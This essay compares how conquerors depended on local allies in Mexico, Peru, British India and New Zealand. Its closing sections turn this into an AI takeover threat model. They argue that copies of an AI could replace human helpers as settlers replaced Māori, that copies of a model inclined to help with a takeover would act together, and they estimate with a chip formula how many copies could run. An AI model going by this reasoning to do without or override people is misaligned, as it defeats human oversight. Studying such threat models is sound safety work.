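One explanation is that allies kept what they had for as long as the Spaniards needed them as soldiers. The best evidence comes from the northern frontier, where the Spaniards had been fighting nomadic peoples, whom they called Chichimecs, for some forty years. In 1591 the viceroy asked Tlaxcala for 400 families to settle there as farmers and set an example. The Tlaxcalans negotiated terms before anyone left:

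- The settlers and their descendants would rank as hidalgos, the lowest grade of Spanish nobility, and would be free of tribute and forced labour for ever.
- They could carry arms and ride saddled horses.
- Spaniards could not live among them or take their land.

These were better terms than Tlaxcala itself had, and the Crown granted them while the council at home was failing. Gibson notes that some Tlaxcalans joined the expeditions to escape conditions in the province, which would have weakened the settlers' bargaining position, but the viceroy had few other people to send. The settlers also remained useful because they kept defending the frontier, and their town beside Saltillo kept its own council until after Mexican independence. In Cuzco, the Cañari similarly avoided tribute by serving the Spanish authorities as guards long after the Inca siege.

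Military usefulness explains much less about Tlaxcala itself. The Crown did not need a Tlaxcalan army in the 1780s, when the province held off Puebla. Huejotzinco had sent men on campaign after campaign and still had to pay a crushing tribute.

Access to royal courts let allies ask for something in return for services they could no longer withhold. It worked best when a powerful Spaniard wanted the same result. In 1531 Huejotzinco gave evidence in Cortés's lawsuit against the officials who had governed Mexico while he was in Spain. They had taken tribute from the city, which he regarded as his. The city's people submitted painted records of what they had handed over, and in 1538 the Crown ordered the return of two thirds of it. When they wrote to the king in 1560, they had no such partner. The Huanca had good records and a representative in Spain, and got honours for one family. Even a favourable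 ruling from Spain depended on officials in America who were willing to carry it out.

That leaves the Crown's wish to keep its own settlers in check. *An Alternative to Encomienda* notes that if the colonists had got the hereditary grants they wanted, the Crown could have expected little profit from its empire. Every community that stayed out of encomienda paid its tribute to the king, so by protecting Tlaxcala he also protected his income. Gibson similarly describes the good years around 1550 as an almost accidental match between the province's old social order and the king's humanitarian programmes.

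If this explanation is right, the privileges that lasted should be the ones that cost the Crown little. They mostly are:

| Privilege | Who would lose if it was honoured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| City title and coat of arms | Nobody | Lasted |
| Freedom from encomienda | Settlers who wanted the grant | Lasted |
| Freedom from tribute | The Crown | Never took effect |
| Freedom from labour outside the province | Spanish farmers and builders nearby | Never took effect |
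| Protection of native land | Settlers who wanted land | Land grants multiplied anyway |

The last two rows fit less well, because settlers were again the main group who stood to lose. The difference is probably enforcement. The king could keep Tlaxcala out of encomienda by not granting it to anyone, but to protect its fields he needed local officials an ocean away to turn down their own neighbours year after year.

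The Crown's quarrel with its settlers was most violent in Peru. In 1542 Charles V tried to phase out encomiendas, and the settlers there rebelled and killed his viceroy. The Huanca supplied the royal army that put down the rebellion, as well as the force that defeated another Spanish rebel in 1554. During those years they had supplies that both the Crown and its enemies wanted. When Toledo arrived, the Spanish civil wars had been over for fifteen years, so he could reorganise the valley without worrying that its lords might feed a rival army.

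## Checking whether the dependence faded in British India

The Huanca lost their leverage once the Spaniards in Peru stopped fighting each other, but the British in India still needed local help long after they had won. The East India Company, a London trading company with its own army, took over Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s and controlled nearly the whole subcontinent by 1849. By then it employed far more Indian soldiers than when it started, and Britain still relied on Indian soldiers when it gave up India in 1947.

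### How the Company recruited and paid

Most of these soldiers were sepoys, Indian infantrymen who served under British officers for monthly pay. They were auxiliaries and had no ruler of their own to bargain for them. In the north, where soldiering for hire was an old and respectable trade, the Company recruited mainly high-caste Hindus from landholding families in and around Oudh, a kingdom on the Ganges plain.

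David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, puts a sepoy's basic pay at seven rupees a month, when field labourers earned between two and six. A private in one of the Company's European regiments got just over ten, and a private in the British Army about fifteen. European soldiers also had to sail for several months to reach India, and many soon fell ill. Herring, in the journal *Essays in History*, notes that Indian recruits were easier to find, used to the climate and much less prone to disease.

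The Company also paid pensions, which few Indian rulers did. A sepoy who was unfit for duty after fifteen years of service could draw four rupees a month for life, and by 1851 the Bengal Army had more than 22,000 pensioners. Only the Company was likely to keep paying them, so every sepoy had a reason to want it to survive.

In the early days a dissatisfied soldier could change employers. Madar Khan, an Indian officer, left in 1797 because his European commander had jailed a local holy man. He took several dozen sepoys with him to the state of Hyderabad, which gave him a promotion and better pay (Cambridge University Press, 2022). But the Company kept annexing or subduing the states that might have hired such men. By 1856 Hyderabad was a subordinate ally, and sepoys who wanted a different employer would have had to put a former ruler back in power.

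An unsigned blog post, *East India Company armies on the eve of the Indian rebellion* (2013), gives the strength of the Company's three regional armies in 1857:

| Army | British | Indian | Indians per Briton* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 21,432 | 137,571 | 6.4 |
| Madras | 8,708 | 49,252 | 5.7 |
| Bombay | 9,360 | 44,928 | 4.8 |
| All three | 39,500 | 231,751 | 5.9 |

*Calculated here.

Local forces and military police bring the Indian total to 311,038. Better sources give similar figures. David counts 43,000 Europeans in India before the rebellion, and the National Army Museum's *Why did the Indian Mutiny happen?* gives 24,000 Europeans and 135,000 Indians in the Bengal Army. The British therefore made up between 11 and 16% of the soldiers. That share was much larger than the Spaniards' at Tenochtitlan, but it excludes the Indian porters, water carriers and cooks who worked for the same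 armies, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company*.

The Company had only a few thousand sepoys in the 1750s. A table on the Victorian Web lists 235,684 Indian troops in 1845. Many were needed to hold territory already conquered, because every new province had treasuries, prisons and roads to guard. In 1833 the governor-general, William Bentinck, found that on one count only 42% of the men at the main Bengal stations were free to respond to an emergency. In 1849 and 1850, just after the conquest of the Punjab, more than 30,000 Bengal soldiers guarded government money, including the taxes that paid for the army.

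### Disputes over dress, pay and the sea

Bentinck had already faced a sepoy mutiny as governor of Madras. In 1806 an order banned beards and caste marks on parade and introduced a new kind of turban. Sepoys at the fort of Vellore suspected a plan to make them Christians. They rose and killed more than a hundred British soldiers before cavalry from a nearby garrison, some of it Indian, retook the fort. The Company executed the leaders, but it also withdrew the order and recalled Bentinck.

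The sepoys at Barrackpore, near Calcutta, got no such concession in 1824. Their regiment had orders to march to the war in Burma. Sepoys normally paid to move their own baggage, which David says usually cost more than the extra allowance they received on the march. The regiment refused to go unless the Company helped with the cost. The commander-in-chief surrounded them with European troops and opened fire with artillery, killing perhaps 180 men.

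Field allowances caused the most persistent trouble. After the Company annexed Sind in 1843, four Bengal regiments objected to serving in this unhealthy and expensive province without the extra allowance that earlier troops had drawn. The Company disbanded one regiment, sentenced 38 men of another to punishments ranging from five years in prison to death, and discharged 281 men from the other two. The next governor-general, Henry Hardinge, granted troops in Sind an extra two rupees a month, though he tightened the rules on compensation for high food prices. Hardinge had noticed that sepoys saw collective bargaining as a legitimate "means to obtain a justifiable end" and not as disloyalty, even when it led to mutiny.

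Sepoys serving in the Punjab had received extra pay because it counted as foreign service. Most of them lost that pay in 1849, when the Company annexed the province they had helped conquer, and several regiments protested. The commander-in-chief, Charles Napier, restored the more generous food compensation without asking the government, and the resulting quarrel led to his departure from India.

Sea travel was another point of dispute, because many high-caste Hindus believed they would lose their caste if they crossed the sea. Most Bengal regiments had enlisted to serve only where they could march, and in 1852 one regiment refused to sail to Burma and was not made to go. From 1856 the Company required new recruits to serve wherever it sent them. Serving men kept their old terms, but the change worried them too because they expected their sons and nephews to enlist after them.

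These concessions were small for an army that the Company could not do without. Basic pay was the same in 1857 as it had been around 1800, while the price of grain had nearly doubled. The Company could hold out against any single regiment because it could use troops from elsewhere to make an example of it, then recruit replacements from the villages. To win larger concessions, the regiments had to act at the same time.

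### Who rebelled in 1857

The Bengal Army came close to doing so. In early 1857 a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle, which soldiers had to bite open, were greased with cow and pig fat, which would have defiled Hindus and Muslims respectively. On 10 May the regiments at Meerut mutinied. They went to Delhi and proclaimed the last Mughal emperor, who lived there on a British pension, ruler of India. Within six weeks, 39 of the 74 regiments of Bengal Native Infantry had mutinied at least in part or been disbanded.

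Historians disagree about why the sepoys rebelled. S. N. Sen and R. C. Majumdar, who both published histories for the 1957 centenary, thought the sepoys were mainly defending their religion. David argues that the cartridges were a pretext, and that the men wanted better pay, promotion and a new employer. His evidence on earlier disputes is strong, and many mutineers did go straight to Indian rulers and offer their services. He also cites the official inquiry's failure to mention religion, but this proves little, because the government had asked the inquiry how to organise the army, not why it had rebelled. Many sepoys may have had both motives.

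David also estimates what happened to each regiment in 1857 and 1858. The figures below are totals of his counts of officers and men for five parts of the Indian forces in the north.

| Force | Mutinied | Disarmed or disbanded | Stayed loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal Native Infantry | 36,750 | 23,837 | 5,748 |
| Bengal Irregular Cavalry | 3,309 | 3,120 | 2,149 |
| Oudh Irregular Force | 8,929 | 340 | 21 |
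| Six local battalions, mostly Sikh or Gurkha | 505 | 0 | 4,939 |
| Punjab Irregular Force | 3 at most | 3 at most | 12,697 |

Many of these numbers are rounded estimates. The middle column is hard to interpret because British officers often disarmed regiments that had done nothing, and some of those men would never have rebelled. Even so, the British lost the use of more than nine tenths of their main infantry force in the north. The worst losses were in Oudh, which the Company had annexed the year before.

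At Cawnpore, the mutineers turned to Nana Sahib, the adopted son of a deposed ruler, and reportedly offered him a choice between a kingdom and death. According to a British officer's later inquiry, one of his advisers told him that there was barely one European in India for every four Indian soldiers, and that the Europeans were powerless without those soldiers. There were even fewer Europeans than the adviser said, but he wrongly assumed that the other Indian soldiers would join the mutiny.

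Hardly any Madras Army troops mutinied, and many Bombay regiments helped put down the rebellion. In the Punjab, the British disarmed the Bengal regiments and raised thousands of new soldiers from Sikhs and Muslims. Bengal sepoys had helped conquer the Sikhs only eight years before, so the two groups had little affection for each other, and recruits could hope for plunder in Delhi. When a British-led force stormed Delhi in September, more than half its men were Indians or Gurkhas, and most of the reinforcements from Britain had yet to arrive. If the Punjab had risen as Oudh did, the British would probably have lost northern India, at least until they could bring a new army by sea.

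The Indian princes were allies in the full sense, with armies and aims of their own. Most of them stayed out of the rebellion or helped the British. Scindia, the maharaja of Gwalior, faced a mutiny by several thousand troops whom British officers had commanded in his state. He stalled them for four months with promises and excuses, which kept them out of the fighting until the British were strong enough to beat them. The British agent at his court thought that the whole revolt would have changed character if Scindia had joined it, and that he stayed loyal because he believed the British would win. Scindia may have been less sure of this, since a letter attributed to him, dated November 1857, congratulates a rebel ruler on driving out the English and offers him troops.

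### Dividing the army

In 1858 the British Crown took over the Company's territories and its army, and a royal commission under Jonathan Peel, the secretary of state for war, considered how to prevent another rebellion. It reported in March 1859. Britain followed its main recommendations fairly closely:

- India should have about 80,000 European soldiers, nearly twice as many as before.
- There should be at most two Indian soldiers for every European in Bengal, and three in Madras and Bombay.
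- Europeans should man nearly all the artillery.
- Indian regiments should draw on a mixture of peoples and castes, and all regular soldiers should enlist for service anywhere.

The first two measures were expensive, and the new men could bargain too. When the Crown tried to transfer the Company's European soldiers to the British Army in 1859, the soldiers objected that they had signed up with the Company on better terms. According to *Composition of the British Army after the Mutiny*, the government avoided a mutiny by letting them keep some of their privileges.

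Officials disagreed about how to mix the regiments. Charles Wood, who became secretary of state for India in 1859, wrote that he wanted each regiment to differ from its neighbour, so that if one mutinied, the next would be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it". The army tried several systems side by side, including regiments in which men of different castes and regions served in the same companies. By the early 1880s commanders were reporting that the men in these mixed companies had come to see each other as comrades. For that reason, the army abolished mixed companies in 1883 and put different groups into separate companies or regiments.

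By then the government was recruiting mostly in the Punjab, Nepal and the north-west frontier. In 1893 only nine of the 64 Bengal infantry regiments consisted of high-caste Hindus, the group that had dominated the army before 1857. The government now depended less on these men but still needed Indian soldiers as much as before, much as Cortés needed Tlaxcala less once he had Texcoco as an ally. British officials concluded, on poor evidence, that some peoples were naturally loyal. Nearly half of the Bombay Army's Indian soldiers in 1858 came from the same broad region as the Bengal mutineers, and most of them had stayed at their posts. David thinks they stayed because the Bombay Army had better discipline and promoted by merit.

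The government also made service more attractive by giving Indian officers more responsibility and better pay, and by replacing the hated stiff hats and tight coats with turbans and looser tunics. Sepoys had complained about the uniform for decades without result. The only improvement they had got before 1857 was a lighter rifle, which used the greased cartridges. Half a century of mutinies had not raised their basic pay, which stayed at seven rupees until 1895. It went up to nine only after the army had struggled for years to find recruits, because other work had become more attractive.

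The princes gained more. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to honour their treaties and to annex no more territory, and most of their states survived until 1947. The National Army Museum describes these states as semi-independent, with armies that had fought beside the Company's in many campaigns. Britain now valued the princes as a barrier against another general revolt, so it still had a reason to keep those promises.

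### From the world wars to 1947

The new arrangements worked in that nothing like 1857 happened again. David counts twenty mutinies between 1858 and 1947, half of them during the world wars. Most of those before 1939 were small protests over pay, promotion or conditions, and sepoys used violence against their officers in only one, at Singapore in 1915. The ratio of one British soldier to two Indians held until 1914, and it was still one to 2.4 when the secretary of state for India gave Parliament the figure in May 1930 (Hansard 1930).

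But Britain also expanded the army's role. *Indian Army*, an encyclopedia article, says the government saw it mainly as a means of keeping order inside India until the late 1880s. In the First World War, well over a million Indians served, most of them overseas, while Britain moved many of its own regiments out of India to fight. About 2.5 million Indians served in the Second. Britain could keep safe ratios of British to Indian troops in peacetime, but relaxed them when it needed soldiers most.

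Britain also had to offer something in return. In August 1917, with the war going badly, the British government promised India gradual progress towards self-government. In March 1942, after Japan had taken Singapore and Rangoon, the capital of Burma, Britain sent the minister Stafford Cripps to offer full self-government once the war was over. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, refused. It wanted real power immediately and had little reason to trust a promise that Britain would have to keep only after the danger had passed. Britain jailed the Congress leaders later that year and went on recruiting, and although Congress spoke for a great many Indians, it could not stop young men in the Punjab from enlisting.

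Indian soldiers became less dependable when the war ended. In late 1945 the British tried officers of the Indian National Army, a force of former prisoners of war and civilians who had fought on Japan's side. The trials caused such anger, some of it among serving troops, that the commander-in-chief cancelled the first three defendants' sentences of transportation. In February 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy in Bombay went on strike over bad food and racial abuse. Within days the mutiny spread to dozens of ships and about 20,000 men. It collapsed in less than a week, partly because Congress leaders told the sailors to surrender. But British officials could no longer assume that Indian forces would put down a mass revolt.

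The civil administration also depended on Indians. They had always done most of its clerical work, and by the 1940s they held about half the posts in the small elite service that ran the districts. Britain had neither the money nor the men to replace them, and it left in August 1947.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The historian Ronald Robinson built a general theory on histories like this one in *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism* (1972). He argued that European governments wanted trade and security overseas, but their voters would not pay for large armies of occupation, so the governments had to rule through local people. Robinson called these people collaborators, and the Europeans gave them offices, land, contracts or protection from their rivals. Collaborators who gave the Europeans too much lost their own followers, and if the Europeans favoured one group too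 heavily, the others united. Robinson thought an empire could survive losing some collaborators if it found new ones, and that it ended when it ran out of them.

The events of 1857 fit this well. Britain lost its main body of collaborators in northern India and survived by finding others in the Punjab. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues similarly count the replacement of chiefs and other traditional intermediaries among the main causes of the end of colonial rule in general.

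*The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010) offers a rival theory, that imperialism is a response to differences in power. Where one side is much stronger, somebody on that side will always try to exploit the difference. The Company's rule was certainly violent, and the sepoys at Barrackpore could not bargain once the guns had opened fire. But most of Britain's strength in India was Indian. Britain could coerce the people of Oudh because Punjabis and Gurkhas would fight for it, so the theory is incomplete without an explanation of why they did.

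Recent work on conquest supports Robinson on that point. In *Networks of Domination*, MacDonald (2014) argues that nineteenth-century European states did best where social conditions let them recruit local collaborators, and that military or technological superiority mattered less than historians had assumed. Jason Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak*, also rejects the idea that Europeans had a general military advantage in earlier centuries. He points out that in Africa and Asia they mostly held small footholds on the coast. A reviewer for StrategyPage accepts much of this but complains that Sharman does not adequately explain British success in India. Collaboration explains part of that success, though many Indian rulers could hire the same kinds of soldiers. The Company could also draw on Bengal's taxes, which helped it pay its men more regularly than its rivals did.

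Robinson's account of how empires end is harder to test. If the only evidence that an empire had run out of collaborators is that it fell, the theory can't be proved wrong. For India, the naval mutiny and the reaction to the trials provide at least some separate evidence. But Britain also came out of the war deeply in debt, with a government that had already accepted Indian independence in principle. It might have left at about the same time even if the army had stayed loyal.

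Other conquerors might not stay dependent for as long as Britain did. Britain kept needing Indian soldiers because British ones cost roughly one and a half to two times as much in wages alone, took months to arrive in the early days, and were always too few. In India it also had no cheaper substitute, such as the settlers who replaced native labour in some other colonies.

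## Testing the exception of conquerors who brought their own population

By 1901 New Zealand had about 770,000 settlers and only 46,000 Māori, its native people. Its government could find nearly all the soldiers, workers and taxpayers it needed among the settlers, which Britain could never do in India. The same became true in the United States, Canada and Australia.

This kind of conquest is settler colonialism, in which newcomers replace the native population instead of ruling and taxing it. Patrick Wolfe, its best-known theorist, argued in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) that settlers come for land. The East India Company wanted the farmers of Bengal to stay and pay taxes, whereas a sheep farmer in Australia wanted the people living on his land to leave. Wolfe called the result a "logic of elimination". He distinguished this from genocide, though he thought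 it had sometimes taken that form. Settler governments also drove native people away, absorbed them into settler society, or broke up their common land into private plots that settlers could buy.

On this view, native people are no longer protected by their usefulness to the conquerors. A mine owner who depends on native workers loses money if they die or run away, so they have some leverage over him. A farmer who brings his own labourers and wants only the land loses nothing if the native people die or leave.

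But that protection was never reliable. Cyrus Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, gives the example of the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned privately from 1885 to 1908. Its managers badly needed African labour, and they used such violence to get it that hundreds of thousands of people died, perhaps millions. The managers presumably thought they could always replace one worker with another.

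### The animals and crops that came with the settlers

The historian Alfred Crosby explained the settlers' success by what they brought with them. In *Explanations* (2015), a chapter of *Ecological Imperialism*, he uses "portmanteau biota" to mean the Europeans and all the organisms they brought. He thinks New Zealand and the other "Neo-Europes", his term for the overseas lands that came to resemble Europe, are largely products of this biota's runaway spread. In *The Columbian Exchange*, he notes that people took their crops and farm animals deliberately and their weeds, vermin and diseases accidentally.

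The animals and crops carried goods and supplied food, two jobs for which Cortés had needed allies. A settler family with oxen, sheep and seed wheat could move its own goods and, after a harvest or two, feed itself. The animals also multiplied without further shipments.

Native people could use the new species too, so the outcome was less automatic than Crosby's account can make it seem. Māori quickly took up pigs and potatoes. Pool and Kukutai's *Taupori Māori* says this made them less likely to go hungry and so less vulnerable to infection. New diseases still killed a great many of them.

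### Settlers who needed native workers

Schayegh argues that Wolfe's scheme fits Australia best because Wolfe modelled it on Australia, where frontier violence was exceptionally intense and the immigrants were overwhelmingly British. Elsewhere, many settlers needed native workers. In Kenya, some African leaders forced their own people to work for the settler state. In Palestine before 1948, Jewish landowners with large holdings employed tens of thousands of Palestinians because they were cheaper than Jewish workers, which angered the Jewish labour movement. Even in Australia, cattle stations employed Aboriginal stockmen. In 1966 the Gurindji people of the Northern Territory went on strike for equal pay and won with the help of trade unions.

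Wolfe classed South Africa as a colony with settlers, not a settler colony. He thought colonisers across Africa had mainly wanted labour. The historian Robin Kelley disputes this in Verso's *Forum on Patrick Wolfe*. Settlers could want both land and workers, and Englert (2020), in *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession*, points out that some settler colonies switched between treating native people as workers and treating them as obstacles. Settlers who needed a people's labour might no longer need it a generation later.

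Schayegh also complains that the field Wolfe helped to found generally counts a place as a settler colony only if the settlers became a majority and won independence. This excludes the failures, so settler colonies succeed by definition. The excluded cases are useful for judging dependence because they ended differently. In Algeria in 1954, about a million settlers lived among more than eight million Muslims. The French army backed them, but they lost the country eight years later. White minorities also lost power in Kenya, Rhodesia and South Africa. Many things contributed to these defeats, but settlers who remained a minority were usually also too few to do without native labour.

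### The settlers' first allies

Settlers who became the majority had usually started out with native allies, because there were very few settlers at first. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes such a period around the Great Lakes of North America between 1650 and 1815. The French there were a few scattered traders, priests and soldiers. They could not command the native nations, many of whom were refugees from wars with the Iroquois, but those nations wanted French goods and help against their enemies. Both sides therefore had to find ways of dealing with each other that both would accept. The French governor became a "father" to his allies, which to them meant that he had to give presents and settle quarrels but had no right to issue orders.

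The nations could also take their furs and friendship to the British. They seemed to lose that option when Britain conquered Canada. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the presents because he saw no more reason to give them in return for good behaviour. In 1763 warriors from several nations, the best known being the Ottawa leader Pontiac, captured eight British forts. The British then resumed the presents.

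After American independence, the native nations could still turn to the British in Canada as an alternative to the United States. During the War of 1812 Britain wanted a separate native territory south of the Great Lakes, but it dropped this demand to get peace in 1814. After that the nations had no second power to turn to. Settlers were also pouring in, and the federal census count for Ohio rose from about 45,000 people in 1800 to 581,000 in 1820. These newcomers wanted land and had little use for native hunters or warriors.

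The nations lost a second power to bargain with and their advantage in numbers within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say which loss did more damage. But in 1763, when the British had only a few small garrisons around the lakes, the nations could still force them to change policy despite having already lost the French. This suggests that numbers mattered at least as much as having two powers to play against each other.

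In Queensland, in north-eastern Australia, settlers relied on native auxiliaries instead of allies. The Native Police, which began patrolling there in 1849, consisted of small detachments of Aboriginal troopers under white officers. They killed large numbers of Aboriginal people on the frontier. Officers preferred to recruit troopers from distant districts, who had no relatives among the people they attacked and faced a long, dangerous journey home if they deserted, though many deserted anyway. But the troopers were few, had no leaders to bargain for them, and served a colony whose settler population kept growing, so they never had anything like the sepoys' leverage. The colony reduced the force when the frontier wars ended.

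### When settlers outnumbered Māori

In an interview on The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism*, Wolfe said that native people become "demographically overwhelmed". New Zealand's population figures are good enough to date this to within a year or two. The figures below come from Te Ara, the country's online encyclopedia.

| Year | Settlers | Māori | Māori share of the total* |
|---|---|---|---|
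| 1840 | 2,000 | 80,000 | 98% |
| 1858 | 59,000 | 56,000 | 49% |
| 1874 | 299,000 | 47,000 | 14% |
| 1881 | 488,000 | 46,000 | 9% |
| 1891 | 624,000 | 44,000 | 7% |
| 1896 | 701,000 | 42,000 | 6% |
| 1901 | 770,000 | 46,000 | 6% |

*Calculated here.

Settlers probably became the majority in 1858. In *Population Statistics Table*, the registrar-general, John Bennett, reported 59,254 Europeans in December of that year, up from 26,707 seven years earlier. Chapple, in *From Missionary Counts to the First Official Māori Census of 1858*, gives the Māori total as 56,049. Officials did most of that count between September 1857 and September 1858. If the European population grew at a steady rate, it passed the Māori total in the middle of 1858. Chapple warns that the Māori census had considerable technical problems. If it missed one person in ten, settlers became the majority in the first half of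 1859 instead.

The Māori population in 1840 is much less certain. Several estimates from the early 1840s are between 107,000 and 120,000. The people who made them usually multiplied the number of fighting men in each district by three. Pool and Kukutai prefer a range of 70,000 to 90,000. On any of these figures, there were at least 35 Māori for every settler.

Māori had good reason to count fighting men. Chapple explains that tribes settled their disputes by war, so each needed to know its own strength and its rivals'. Some Māori later resisted the government's censuses because they feared that officials wanted to find out how well they could fight.

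Immigration affected when settlers became the majority far more than disease did. If the Māori population had stayed at 80,000 and the settler population had kept growing as it did in the 1850s, settlers would have outnumbered Māori in 1861, only about three years later than they actually did. Even if there had been 120,000 Māori, settlers would have outnumbered them by about 1865. A larger Māori population might have deterred some migrants, but the gold rushes of the early 1860s brought in many more than this calculation assumes.

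### Land and bargaining power

In 1840 settlers in New Zealand bought much of their food from Māori growers and needed the goodwill of local chiefs. That year Britain and many of the chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which promised Māori continued possession of their land. The Ministry for Culture and Heritage's *Māori and European population numbers, 1838–1901* suggests that the overwhelming Māori majority may have made chiefs more willing to sign. With only 2,000 settlers there, signing must have seemed to carry little risk.

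Māori lost land sooner than we would expect from the population figures. Pool and Kukutai say that 65% of it had passed out of Māori ownership by 1860. The government had bought most of this, and much of it was in the South Island, where few Māori lived. But Māori were still the majority or close to it at the time, so numbers can't be the whole explanation. A chief who sold land in 1848 could not know how many settlers would follow, and had he refused, a rival with some claim to the same land might have sold it instead. In 1858 several North Island tribes chose a king, partly so that they could refuse to sell together.

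After 1858 the government depended much less on finding a willing seller. War broke out in 1860 over a disputed purchase at Waitara, in Taranaki, and in 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, where the Māori king had his main support. The government then confiscated vast areas of land from the tribes it regarded as rebels. The settlers had help from more than 10,000 soldiers sent by Britain, but those soldiers, like the settlers, came by ship from a population that Māori could not reach.

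Many Māori fought on the government's side in these wars. Like the Tlaxcalans, tribes such as Te Arawa and Ngāti Porou had enemies of their own on the other side. Some also wanted to keep the war out of their districts or protect their land from confiscation. These allies became more important in the late 1860s, when Britain withdrew its troops and the settlers were reluctant to pay for a large army. In the last campaign, which ended in 1872, Māori forces under their own commanders did much of the fighting against the guerrilla leader Te Kooti. By then, settlers outnumbered Māori by about five to one.

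So the settlers still needed native allies more than a decade after they had become the majority. The allies received pay, weapons, honours and some land, but little lasting protection. From 1867 Māori elected four members of Parliament, but this applied to all tribes, not only those that had fought for the government. The Native Land Court turned the land of loyal and rebel tribes alike into individual titles that were easier to buy, which Wolfe counted as a method of elimination.

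Losing their land shortened Māori lives. Pool and Kukutai find that child deaths rose markedly in each region after Māori lost their land there, and took decades to fall again. In the 1880s a newborn Māori girl could expect to live a little over 20 years, compared with more than 55 for a newborn settler girl.

### Why Māori did not disappear

Many settlers expected Māori to die out. In 1856 the politician Isaac Featherston said that Europeans had a duty to smooth the pillow of a dying race. The Māori population reached its lowest point in 1896. *‘Improving’ the Māori* (Riddell, 2000) reports that the census that year listed 39,854 people as Māori, and that some of the 5,762 people it called "half-castes" also lived as Māori. A century later 524,031 New Zealanders, about 14% of the population, described themselves as Māori or of Māori descent.

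Māori themselves brought about some of the recovery, including the doctors Māui Pōmare and Peter Buck, who led public health programmes in the early twentieth century. Settler institutions helped as well. The Social Security Act of 1938 gave Māori access to generous welfare, and after the Second World War Māori became useful to the settler economy in a new way, because its growing industries needed workers. In 1975 the government set up the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty that the chiefs had signed 135 years earlier.

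Native people in the other three countries also won land claims and more self-government from the 1960s. Schayegh attributes this to their growing numbers in the cities, organised protest, and governments' concern about their reputation abroad during the Cold War. Wolfe objected that the Australian High Court's recognition of native title in 1992 helped only people who could prove a continuous presence on their land, and that it tied them more closely to the settlers' legal system. That is a fair criticism of how little they got back. But if elimination is defined broadly enough to include citizenship and court victories, it is hard to say what evidence could count against the theory.

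### Comparing settlers with copies

Every settler who could farm, trade or fight made the colonial government less dependent on Māori. Similarly, an AI would have less reason to pay human helpers for any job that its copies could do.

This could also happen much faster with an AI. Between 1840 and 1858, when most of the increase came by ship, New Zealand's settler population doubled roughly every four years. Te Ara's *New Zealand population by ethnicity, 1840–2013* explains that high birth rates then replaced migration as the main source of growth. By 1886 more than half of the settlers had been born in the country, according to Wikipedia's *1886 New Zealand census*. Growth had slowed by then, and the number of settlers rose by less than 60% from 1881 to 1901. Copies of an AI don't have to travel by ship or grow up, so it could start as many as it had chips to run. Māori had about 18 years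 between the treaty and the loss of their majority, and few of them seem to have foreseen how soon that would happen. People who worked alongside an AI might have much less time to notice that it could do without them.

The history of the settler colonies doesn't show that an AI would eliminate people it no longer needed. Māori lost most of their leverage and land, but they survived and later recovered some of both. They could appeal to a treaty, to courts and Parliament, and to settlers who thought their own government had behaved badly. Copies of a single model might not disagree among themselves the way settlers did about what they owed native people. Whether a misaligned AI would keep a treaty depends on its goals, which we can't infer from how settlers behaved.

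The comparison is weakest for physical work. Settlers could plough, build, carry rifles and raise children who would do the same, and they brought animals that bred. Copying an AI doesn't produce a body that can do this work. Until an AI had enough robots, it would need people to do it, much as the French on the Great Lakes needed native hunters and warriors.

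## Matching the allies' jobs to copies of an AI

Much of the work allies did for conquerors needed little physical strength. Malintzin interpreted, Tlaxcalans explained how the Aztecs fought, and Indian clerks handled most of the paperwork of British rule. An AI might give this kind of work to copies of itself, even if it still needed people as soldiers, porters and maintenance workers. By 2026 AI companies were running enough copies at once to give some idea of how well copies would do this work.

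### What copying gives an AI

Every copy of an AI starts with all the model's skills. Britain needed months to ship a soldier to India, and Malintzin had to learn Spanish before she could interpret for Cortés without a second interpreter. A company with spare chips can start a thousand more copies of a skilled AI translator almost at once. It pays for the chips and electricity, but not for wages or pensions.

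Copies also share the tendencies that the model acquired in training, so copies in the same situation will tend to act alike. This matters because helpers can bargain hard only if they act together, which India's soldiers failed to do in 1857. The AI doesn't have to win its copies over one at a time if the model is inclined to help with a takeover, but if the model is inclined to refuse, making more copies won't help, because they will tend to refuse too. Copies can still act differently, since what each one does also depends on its instructions and on what it has read so far.

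Copying doesn't produce chips, electricity, bodies, or legal and political standing. The supply of chips puts a ceiling on the number of copies:

**copies = chips × output per chip ÷ output each copy needs**

Output here means tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. As an invented example, suppose an AI has 100,000 chips, each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, and each copy needs 50 tokens a second to work at a useful speed. Together the chips would produce 100 million tokens a second, enough for 2 million copies.

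Better figures now exist for output per chip. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates what 3.4 million Nvidia chips could produce if all were running Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that each user wants at least 35 tokens a second. The estimate depends heavily on how much text a copy has to take into account. The chips must process all of that text before the copy can write anything, and then read a stored record of it from memory for every new token.

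| Text each copy keeps in view | Output of all 3.4 million chips, per second | Output per chip, per second* | Copies on 100,000 chips* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 5,900 tokens | 17 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 1,800 tokens | 5 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 150 tokens | 420,000 |

*Calculated here. The last column assumes 35 tokens a second per copy, the slowest speed Epoch AI allows, so it gives upper limits.

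The bottom row is probably the closest to what a takeover would need. A copy that answers short questions needs only a few pages of text, but one that runs a department or plans a campaign has to keep track of closer to a book's worth. With 100,000 chips, the AI could then run at most 420,000 copies, about a fifth of the number in the invented example. The leading companies' models may need either more or less computing power than Kimi K2.6.

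### How many workers a copy is worth

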